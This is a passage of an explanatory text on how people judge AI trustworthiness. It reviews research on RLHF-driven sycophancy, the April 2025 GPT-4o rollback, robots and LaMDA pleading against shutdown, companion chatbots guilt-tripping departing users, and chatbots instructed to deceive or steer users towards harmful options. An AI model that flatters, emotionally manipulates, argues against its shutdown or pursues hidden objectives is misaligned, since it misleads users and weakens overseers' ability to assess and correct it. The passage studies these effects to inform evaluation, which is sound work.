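The experimenters picked Nexi's gestures one by one. A developer who trains a language model on human approval doesn't have to pick any cues, because training can produce them. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. The language model then produces many replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

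The people who compare replies judge them in very short sessions. If they cannot check whether a reply is correct, they have to go by how it looks. Anything that makes a reply look trustworthy then raises its score, whether or not it makes the reply more reliable. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model aiming to deceive.

One likely product of this process is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when that isn't warranted. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reported it in five AI assistants of the time. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. Such an apology looks like humility,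 but a user can't tell from it whether the first answer was wrong.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training. They had a language model score each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They then fitted the equation

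$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ shows how much raters favour the feature, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. As the researchers selected more strongly for replies that scored well on Claude 2's preference model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

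Newer work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and more sensible than this history might imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable replies were in three sets of human comparisons, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

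Much of the raters' preference for agreement appeared where users were right. But in Chatbot Arena, raters also favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims by 23.4 points, whereas raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured disagreement with them. What a model learns from approval therefore depends on who gives it and what they think they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even data that reward agreement for good reasons could teach a model simply that agreement is rewarded.

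Developers can also have a language model, instead of human raters, judge replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write such criteria for 20 desirable values, including empathy and supportiveness. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on criteria that emphasised each value and, separately, on criteria that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases when trained on criteria for the values and 36.9 per cent when trained on criteria for their opposites.

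This difference is only 3 points, and the researchers deliberately chose values likely to produce one. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment does show how a developer can ask for a virtue and get its outward signs, because the written description of supportiveness included validating a user's views.

### How agreement affects a judge's trust

Sycophancy can mislead judges by making them trust an agent more. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. People who had dealt with a sycophantic model trusted it more, although it also left them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

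The most realistic of the experiments resembled a short assessment session. Each of 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o over eight rounds of conversation. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. In a preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that, on a scale from 0 to 7, people rated the agreeable version about 0.4 points higher on performance trust (qualities such as being capable and dependable) and about 0.45 points higher on moral trust (qualities such as truthfulness, integrity and goodwill).

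A judge who assessed a model's integrity in this way would therefore have partly measured whether it took her side. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the experiment had no neutral version. People may have lost trust in a model that condemned whatever they had done as much as they gained trust in one that approved of it. Participants also did not seem to discount the flattery. They described the sycophantic model with words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as others described the critical one that way.

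An earlier experiment in the same preprint separated the effect of tone from that of agreement. In it, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma that someone had posted on an online forum, then read a single reply written either neutrally or as a close friend would write it. The friendly style raised moral trust by about 0.4 points when the reply disagreed with the reader, but not when it agreed. Warmth may matter most when an agent has something unwelcome to say, and saying it gently is often kind. But a few phrases of concern can also make an agent that disagrees with its judge look more moral, even though its advice is the same.

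### Warmth and accuracy

Judges who trusted warm models would do well by accident if those models were also more reliable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how training a model for warmth alone affects its reliability. They defined warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, which makes it a form of apparent trustworthiness.

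The researchers took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, and human raters confirmed that the results seemed warmer. They then compared each model with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 points higher on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 points higher on conspiracy theories and 4.9 points higher on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, starting from error rates between 4 and 35 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user added a false belief to the question, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.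 It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deference to it.

Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, terse rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warmth, rather than retraining itself, therefore probably caused the warm models' mistakes, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, except for the smallest, did about as well on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only these checks would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

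In these five models, the same training strengthened a sign of trustworthiness and weakened the trait itself. Companies can train for both qualities at once, so the warmest assistant on the market is not necessarily the least accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest doing this with examples of warm but honest disagreement. They also note that questions combining sadness, a false belief and a matter of fact may be rare in real use. Still, a judge who knows only that an agent is warm has no good reason to think it more accurate than a cold one.

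### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testers' impressions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, conflicted with measurements. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

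The update had done well in the tests OpenAI relied on. Its results were generally good in automated evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users to compare their reactions and habits with those of other users. Those who received it seemed to like it. The safety evaluations concentrated on harm that malicious users might do, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

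OpenAI says its own experts had also spent "significant time" talking with the model. It informally calls these sessions "vibe checks" and uses them to catch problems that the other tests miss. None of the experts explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were worried about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions.

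By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that GPT-4o was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Its early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

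OpenAI has since called the release "the wrong call" and concluded that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the company's biggest mistake seemed to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

The case is good evidence that people can notice things in conversation that measurements miss. It is weaker evidence for trusting brief impressions in general, because the users in the A/B test also formed their impressions from conversation, and those were favourable. The update had been trained partly on the approval of users like them, so they were poorly placed to catch this fault. A model will tend to pass a test that measures the same thing as its training reward.

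Unlike most judges, the testers designed model behaviour for a living, knew OpenAI's written standards for it, and had tried each new model before release. Even so, they noticed something was wrong but did not work out what. OpenAI has not reported how often its testers have the same feeling about updates that turn out to be harmless, so nobody can calculate how much a tester's unease should lower confidence in a model.

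### Trained manners and trained dispositions

Someone could object that this argument separates manner from character too sharply. People also learn courtesy and honesty by being praised and corrected, and an honest upbringing tends to produce both honest manners and honest conduct. Similarly, a model rewarded in training for truthful, considerate replies in a vast range of situations may have acquired a real disposition to give them.

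Some evidence supports this reply. Raters reward truthfulness as well as agreement, and they favour agreement most consistently when it is deserved, so their approval is some evidence of quality. The warmth experiments also suggest that manner is connected to conduct, since changing the models' style changed how they answered factual questions. However, their answers got worse, so training can link manner and conduct in a different direction from the one a judge would assume.

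The replies that help to tell the two apart come from situations where the pleasing answer and the reliable answer differ. Suppose a judge is 80 per cent sure that a polite model has a real tendency to correct its users' mistakes, and thinks that otherwise it has only learned to please. If she asks it an easy question on which she has no opinion, either kind of model will probably answer well, and she learns almost nothing. If she states a false belief with some feeling, a model of the first kind might correct her 90 per cent of the time and a model of the second kind 30 per cent. A correction should then raise her confidence to

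$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.72}{0.78} \approx 92\%.$$

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same 3,298 messages, each designed to invite undeserved agreement, sometimes alone and sometimes after a paragraph describing the user. A description of the user does not change whether a claim is true, so a model that follows the evidence should respond to the claim in the same way. All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when the description was included, by an average of 7 percentage points.

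However, the models differed greatly. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Without any description, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 per cent in one model to 47.88 per cent in another. The users were synthetic, so these figures do not measure how often the models flatter real people. They do suggest that politeness is not equally weak evidence of trustworthiness in every trained model, because some models hardly ever agreed inappropriately under this kind of pressure.

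The judge's manner also affects how the agent responds. Across the 14 models, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2 per cent when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent when the user seemed open to it. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise found that a user's professed certainty affects how sycophantic a model's reply is. A judge who politely invites criticism may therefore get franker answers than an opinionated customer will. She would learn more by presenting the same claim both ways and comparing the answers.

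Evidence from outside the conversation would also help. Researchers could estimate warmth's cue validity by rating the warmth of many models from different developers and comparing the ratings with independent records of the models' accuracy. A model's training also matters. If its developer rewarded it for users' thumbs-up ratings, training would produce a likeable manner whether or not the model was trustworthy. If the developer rewarded only answers that somebody had checked, and the model still turned out considerate and frank, its manner would be better evidence of how it tends to behave.

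## How sympathy for the agent changes the verdict

A judge who finds an agent warm may also start to care what happens to it. When the agent answers promptly, makes a joke or mentions a fear, it gives social cues that for most of history came only from people, and these trigger habits learned with people, such as returning favours and sparing feelings. The judge may then explain the cues as she would in a person, by attributing feelings to the agent. Once she does, she wants to treat it decently as well as find out how it behaves, so it starts to feel unkind to ask a hostile question or recommend that someone switch the agent off.

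This process can stop partway. Many people thank a program out of habit without believing it has feelings, and someone can believe it has feelings and still assess it impartially.

### Social habits with known machines

Very simple programs can set off the habits. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that used fixed rules to build replies from key words in what a person typed. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, so it could answer with questions and didn't need to show any knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, typed a few lines to it and then asked him to leave the room. He was alarmed that brief exposure to such a simple program could affect ordinary people so strongly. This is only an anecdote, and she may just have wanted to keep her employer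 from reading what she typed.

*The Media Equation* (1996), by the Stanford communication researchers Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, describes experiments in which people treated computers much as they treat each other. In one, people who had worked with a computer rated it more favorably when they entered the rating on that computer than when they used a different one, just as people are more tactful to someone's face. Participants also applied gender stereotypes to computers, and gave more help to a computer that had done a lot of work for them.

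These people knew they were using machines. The usual explanation, which Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) summarize in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, is that social cues draw attention to a machine's ability to converse and away from its lack of feelings. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, which reviews later work, people ascribe beliefs and intentions even to systems they acknowledge have none, especially systems that use language and respond to what the person says. Reminding judges that they are talking to a machine may therefore have little effect. Making sure that the agent never collects its own ratings is more useful.

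### Belief, harm and action

Sympathy can affect a judge's belief that the agent is honest, the weight she gives to harming it, and her willingness to act on its behalf. The rule for when to rely on an agent shows the difference between the first two most clearly. Relying on it is better when $p$, the probability that it will do what people need, exceeds $L/(B+L)$, where $B$ is the benefit if it does and $L$ is the loss if it doesn't. If the judge finds the agent more believable because she pities it, she has raised $p$.

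Suppose instead that her estimate of $p$ stays the same, but she minds what a refusal would do to the agent, perhaps because the developer will delete a model that fails. Refusing then has a cost of its own, $H$. Relying on the agent is better when

$$pB - (1-p)L > -H, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{L-H}{B+L}.$$

If the loss is nine times the benefit and a judge gives no weight to the harm of deletion ($H = 0$), she needs to be 90 per cent sure that the agent will behave well before she approves it. If she counts deletion as a harm twice as large as the benefit, she needs to be only 70 per cent sure. A judge who is 80 per cent sure would therefore reject the agent in the first case and approve it in the second, even though her opinion of how it will behave is the same. This makes her approval a misleading guide to the agent's reliability.

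Sympathy can also make someone act on an agent's behalf without deliberating, as Caleb arguably does when he unlocks the doors for Ava in *Ex Machina*. People role-playing a confined AI have also reportedly persuaded their keepers to release them.

### Robots that asked to stay on

Horstmann and colleagues tested whether people would act on a robot's plea. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities with it and answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The researchers told participants they were testing a new algorithm to improve the robot, but an experimenter in another room was choosing its scripted replies.

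The researchers randomly varied how sociable the robot was and whether it objected to being switched off. In the social version, the robot joked, talked about its tastes and said it was looking forward to its birthday. In the functional version, it was polite but only recorded the answers and moved on. After the tasks, the experimenter told each participant through a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." The robot then begged 43 participants not to, saying it was afraid that it would stay dark for good, and said nothing to the other 42.

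Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 (30 per cent) left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 (2 per cent) who did not hear it. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but with so few people, the true figure for those who hear an objection could be anywhere from about 19 to 45 per cent. Whether the robot had been social or functional did not significantly affect the decision.

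The 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave several reasons. Eight felt sorry for it, which was the most common reason. Six did not want to act against its will, three said they had had a free choice, two wondered whether they could continue the interaction, two were afraid of doing something wrong and one was surprised.

The researchers also timed how long the others hesitated before trying to switch the robot off. The averages, in seconds, were:

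| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Functional interaction | 14.4 | 4.3 |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected the robot's plea to delay people most after a friendly conversation, but it did so after a functional one. They suggest that the plea didn't fit the functional group's view of the robot as a plain machine, whereas people who had already heard about its birthday found another emotional remark less puzzling. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The times in the functional group also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, so a few very slow people may have raised the average. Still, the result suggests that even a businesslike agent may be able to sway its judge emotionally.

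Participants liked the friendly social robot more. Those who liked it more reported slightly more stress after the decision, but liking did not explain how long they hesitated.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people hesitated to switch off a robot, but all 38 in the analysis did. Participants first read that switching off the cat-like robot, called iCat, would erase its memory and personality forever. They then spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with it. The robot begged every participant to leave it on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial to switch it off. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* says that an observer forced them to do it, but according to the paper they could have left the robot on.

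People who had played with a clever and agreeable version of the robot took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch it off, while those whose robot was neither took 11.8 seconds. The clever, agreeable group had only eight people, and the researchers urge caution. The robot was also talking during the time they measured, so some of the delay could have been people politely letting it finish.

A plea can also override a direct instruction. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 students in Hungary to switch off a Nao robot after a short task. As each student was about to do so, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. Thirty-five students (33 per cent) left it on. This share did not differ detectably between those who had worked as the robot's equal, supervised it or only talked with it. Every student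 heard the plea, so the experiment did not measure how many would have left a silent robot on, but Horstmann's 1 in 42 suggests that few would have.

The three experiments used different instructions and pleas, and Bartneck's used a different robot, so it is hard to say why a third of people refused in two of them and nobody did in the other. Compassion for a machine also doesn't always stop people from following orders to hurt it. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an experimenter ordered participants to give a robot what they believed were electric shocks. The participants showed discomfort and compassion, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts.

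A machine can also arouse concern without pleading. *It was Tragic* (2025) reports that people interpreted a robot's standard turn-off action in dramatically negative terms. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a language model. A chatbot has no body to go limp, but it can answer each of the judge's doubts, whereas the Nao robot had one scripted objection.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

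In 2022, Google assigned Blake Lemoine, an engineer in its Responsible AI organisation, to check whether its internal conversational system LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe that LaMDA was sentient. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, its apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness convinced him. In a transcript he published, LaMDA also described a deep fear of being turned off.

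Lemoine took his case to Google's managers, who rejected it, and then to the public. He also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. Google put him on leave and later dismissed him, saying he had broken its confidentiality rules. A spokesman said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it. He added that such systems imitate the exchanges in their training text and tend to follow leading questions. Most researchers who commented agreed that when a system trained on human writing talks fluently about feelings, this does not show that it has them.

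The transcript somewhat supports the point about leading questions. Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked whether that was true, and it agreed. When Nitasha Tiku, a Washington Post reporter, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it as a person, so it had acted like the robot she wanted. If he was right, LaMDA's statements about itself depended on what the questioner seemed to expect, which undermines his own evidence as much as hers.

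Google had asked Blake Lemoine to test LaMDA for hateful language. Even a correct finding that LaMDA was sentient would not have shown how often it produced such language. To find that out, a tester has to try many prompts and count the results. Lemoine showed his concern for LaMDA most clearly by risking his job and seeking legal help on its behalf.

The case proves that testers with technical knowledge can be persuaded, but not that this happens often. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. The company had an interest in saying so, and colleagues with milder doubts may have kept quiet. Still, familiarity with AI does not seem to stop people from thinking it is conscious. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites a survey in which most American participants credited language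 models with at least some consciousness, and those more familiar with AI credited them with more.

### Companion chatbots that resist a goodbye

Some commercial products now routinely make emotional appeals. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined six apps that offer friendship, romance or support. For each app, they had GPT-4o play the user 200 times, exchanging four messages with a chatbot and then saying goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the chatbot would suffer if left alone. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, which shows that a friendly chatbot can be built without these appeals.

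A later experiment tested how such replies affect people. Each of 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then sent a farewell. Jessie replied either with a plain goodbye or with one of five manipulative messages. After the plain goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages.

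An appeal to curiosity worked much better than this appeal to pity. When Jessie said it wanted to tell people one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants about their feelings and found that curiosity and anger helped explain why they kept talking, while guilt and enjoyment did not. The researchers had expected little guilt after such a short acquaintance, and their result does not rule out guilt among people who have talked to the same companion for months.

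Participants' replies suggest that politeness also kept them talking. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered the manipulative message. Across the five manipulative messages, about 43 per cent of them were polite to the chatbot, although 75 per cent repeated that they were leaving. When Jessie had said that it needed them, 54 per cent were polite. One participant reassured a pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough". A judge who is equally polite might spend part of a short session reassuring the agent and have less time to question it.

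Emotional appeals can also reduce trust in an agent. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the messages were needy or coercive. An obvious plea for sympathy may therefore make a judge wary, and so be less likely to distort her verdict than a subtle one.

### Pity and reliance

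People may pity an agent without expecting it to do its job well. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave 244 people a chatbot partner for labelling 20 pictures. The chatbot labelled the first 12 correctly and the last eight wrongly, then apologised, gave reasons and promised to do better. Participants felt more empathy for it if it had a human-like identity or used more emotional language, and this empathy made them more willing to comfort and help it.

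Every version of the chatbot had made the same eight mistakes, so better work did not explain the extra goodwill. The goodwill may still have been reasonable, since people who help a struggling partner may improve the joint result. But the researchers measured support for the chatbot, not confidence that its next label would be correct. An assessor who asked only "would you work with it again?" could not distinguish support from confidence.

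One study suggests that crediting an AI system with feelings affects how much people say they trust it more than whether they follow its advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans how far they thought ChatGPT was conscious and capable of 20 mental states, such as reasoning, memory, happiness and fear. They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the people receiving it.

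Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (correlation 0.25), but they were no more likely to follow its advice (correlation −0.10). The researchers found strong evidence against a positive correlation between seeing ChatGPT as conscious and following its advice. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed its advice more often, while those who attributed more emotions to it followed its advice slightly less often.

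Beliefs about consciousness are not the same as sympathy. Colombatto and colleagues also did not manipulate those beliefs, so other differences between participants could explain the pattern. They point out that emotions may matter more for advice about relationships or mental health than for advice about population figures. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that people who believe a machine has a mind will generally follow its advice. It also suggests that trust questionnaires can pick up warm feelings that have little effect on what people do.

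### When concern is warranted

Some concern for AI systems may be justified. Philosophers call a being a moral patient if its interests count for its own sake, and *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) describes substantial uncertainty about whether current or future AI systems are moral patients. The paper studies giving models the option to end a conversation, which developers have already introduced. It argues that if language models are moral patients, people need to understand their preferences and meet their needs. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* warns that chatbots may deceive users into misplaced trust and empathy, but does not rule out that chatbots have some of the mental states people ascribe to them.

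If an agent has interests, a judge is right to include some $H$ in her decision. She might also owe it patience, or an honest explanation of the test. But the agent's having interests would not by itself raise $p$. If it really wanted to stay switched on, she would have reason to be more careful with what it says on that subject, because it would have a motive to say whatever keeps it running.

Treating a model well might make it more reliable. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* speculates that AI systems, like people, are more likely to act out in situations that conflict with their preferences, and that letting them leave could encourage cooperation. Researchers would have to test this prediction by comparing how models behave under different treatment, and a judge's feeling that a model deserves better can't replace that comparison.

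People can often act on concern for the agent without relying on it. A developer that worries about deleting a model can store it, or keep it running without access to email, money or other systems. Refusing to deploy the model then harms it much less, so the judge's threshold moves back towards 90 per cent. Organisers can help by asking separately how people should treat the agent and what they can safely let it do.

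### Prejudice against machines

Some judges make the opposite mistake and judge an agent more harshly because it is a machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes. A judge who does this could reject a system after one error and rely instead on a person who makes more errors.

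Attitudes to robots also affected how people responded to Nao. In Horstmann's experiment, people with strongly negative attitudes took about as long to switch the robot off whether or not it objected, whereas people with milder attitudes took longer when it did. In Hungary, students with more positive attitudes were more likely to leave the robot on. Sceptics did no harm by ignoring these pleas, because the researchers had scripted them and they carried no information about the robot. Ignoring an objection would be harmful, however, if the machine were objecting that a backup had not finished.

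Distrusting machines in general is a poor way to correct for sympathy. Suppose a judge must be 90 per cent sure that a system is trustworthy before she accepts it, and she subtracts 15 points from her estimate for every AI system. She will lower a trustworthy system from 95 per cent to 80 and reject it, and she will be no better at telling it from an untrustworthy one that reached the same 95 per cent by behaving well in the session.

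## Experiments on whether people can spot a deceptive or manipulative AI

Researchers have recently begun giving AI agents secret instructions to test whether people can tell a deceptive system from an honest one. In some experiments, participants know they are looking for a deceiver, while in others they think they are just getting advice.

### A game with one permitted liar

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game that visitors to an Italian science festival played over three days. The player reads a short case file, for instance about an insulting email sent from the festival's account, and then questions two chatbot suspects. She can type up to four questions to each before she must "shut off" the one she thinks is guilty. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and neither had access to the other's conversation.

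The researchers instructed one chatbot to always tell the truth. They told the other that it was guilty and could lie if this helped it survive. It could also tell the truth when that seemed safer, so no single question was sure to expose it.

Players identified the deceptive chatbot in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6 per cent. If they had all guessed, the expected number would be 207.5, with a standard deviation of

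$$\sqrt{415 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 10.2.$$

The actual result is 2.7 standard deviations above half. Guessing would produce a result at least this far from half, in either direction, less than once in 100 times. The players probably had some skill, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 52 to 61 per cent. This calculation treats the games as independent, but people could play more than once, and Candussio and colleagues do not say how many different people played. The evidence may therefore be a little weaker than it looks. The players did about as well as people do at detecting human lies, where average accuracy is 54 per cent.

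Asking more questions did not seem to help. In the 163 games where players used all eight questions, they were right 56.4 per cent of the time. However, players decided when to stop, so the longer games may have been more puzzling.

The players' strategies did not help much either. They asked both chatbots similar questions in about 65 per cent of games, but winners did this barely more often than losers. In 43 per cent of games, they asked about specific facts in the case, such as times and access logs. They won 52.8 per cent of these games and 59.5 per cent of the others. Such questions may not have helped players tell the chatbots apart because both knew the shared facts equally well.

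Players who accused a chatbot directly won 50.6 per cent of their games, compared with 60.2 per cent for those who did not. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the accusers had already settled on a suspect, and that an accusation gives a chatbot the chance to deny it convincingly. These explanations are plausible, but a gap this large would still appear about six times in 100 if accusations made no difference. Players may also have made accusations when they had no better evidence.

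### Cues in the chatbots' style

The deceptive chatbot wrote differently from the truthful one. It asked the player about three times as many questions (0.36 per reply against 0.12), and its replies were about four words shorter on average. It used a hedging expression such as "perhaps" or "I don't remember" in 29.8 per cent of replies, against 16.6 per cent for the truthful chatbot. A logistic regression, a statistical model that combines several measurements to estimate a probability, used these features to identify the deceptive chatbot in 75.6 per cent of games.

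In terms of the lens model, valid cues were available, but the players apparently made little use of them. If each chatbot was the deceiver in about half the games, 75.6 per cent accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.51 between prediction and fact, and the players' 56.6 per cent to only 0.13. With human liars, the main problem seems to be that the cues themselves are weak, so training might help people more with a chatbot like this one than with other people. But Candussio and colleagues do not report how players' verdicts varied with the cues. Players may have overlooked the questions, mistaken them for friendliness, or noticed them and given them too little weight.

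The regression might also do less well in other settings. The researchers repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the games and tested it on the remaining fifth, until they had tested it on every game. This guards against memorising individual games, but every game used the same model and the same few case files. The researchers had also told the deceptive chatbot to "divert" when players asked certain questions. Turning a question back on the player is an obvious way to do that, so this cue may come from the wording of the instructions. A simpler rule, which picks whichever chatbot uses fewer words, was right in 60.8 per cent of games, not far above the players' own accuracy.

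A different kind of lie might have been harder to detect. Players were right only 46.7 per cent of the time when the deceptive chatbot was a villain pretending to be a superhero, compared with 59.9 per cent for the insulting email, though the difference between scenarios was not statistically reliable. The players were a convenience sample of festival visitors, and they played in Italian. The chatbot deceived people because its instructions invited it to, and a model that had acquired a hidden objective in training could behave quite differently.

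### Judging one agent instead of two

The players knew that exactly one of the two chatbots could lie. Someone assessing a single AI system has no such guarantee and no honest agent to compare it with.

Signal detection theory, which studies how people pick out a signal from noise, gives a rough idea of how much the comparison is worth. Suppose that each agent makes a judge somewhat suspicious, and that her suspicion varies from one agent to the next in a bell curve. The curve has the same width for honest and deceptive agents, but deceptive agents seem more suspicious by $d$ standard deviations on average. If she meets one of each, she should pick the more suspicious one. If she meets only one, and it is equally likely to be either, she should call it deceptive when her suspicion is above the midpoint between the two averages. Her chances of being right are

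$$P_{\text{two agents}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P_{\text{one agent}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The players' 56.6 per cent corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.24. With one agent, they would be right about 55 per cent of the time. The regression would fall from 75.6 to about 69 per cent.

These figures are probably too generous. They assume that the judge's suspicions of the two agents vary independently. But some of what makes an agent seem suspicious comes from the case or the questions, and a judge who compares two agents on the same case can discount it. For example, if an agent has asked her three questions in four replies, a judge who has met only that agent cannot tell whether this is unusual. She may also be too ready to believe the agent. This truth bias could not affect the game in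 the same way, because players were not allowed to call both chatbots honest.

A low base rate makes the judge's task harder still, as it does with human liars. If one agent in 20 is deceptive, even a judge as accurate as the regression would be right only about 10 per cent of the time when she called an agent deceptive. If she does not know the base rate, she cannot work out how likely an agent is to be deceptive.

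### Advisers with a hidden objective

People who ask a chatbot for advice are not usually trying to detect deception. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 233 people in a similar position, telling them that the study was about personalised help with decisions.

Half the participants considered three purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a place to buy clothes online. The other half considered three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. For each purchase or problem, participants saw four options, one good and three harmful. A harmful purchase might be a tracker that cost little at first but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

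The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three advisers, all running on GPT-4o. The first had instructions to help the user without bias. The second had a hidden objective to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, with 100 points for success. The third had the same objective and a list of 11 manipulative tactics, including guilt and false urgency. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants for their opinions of the adviser.

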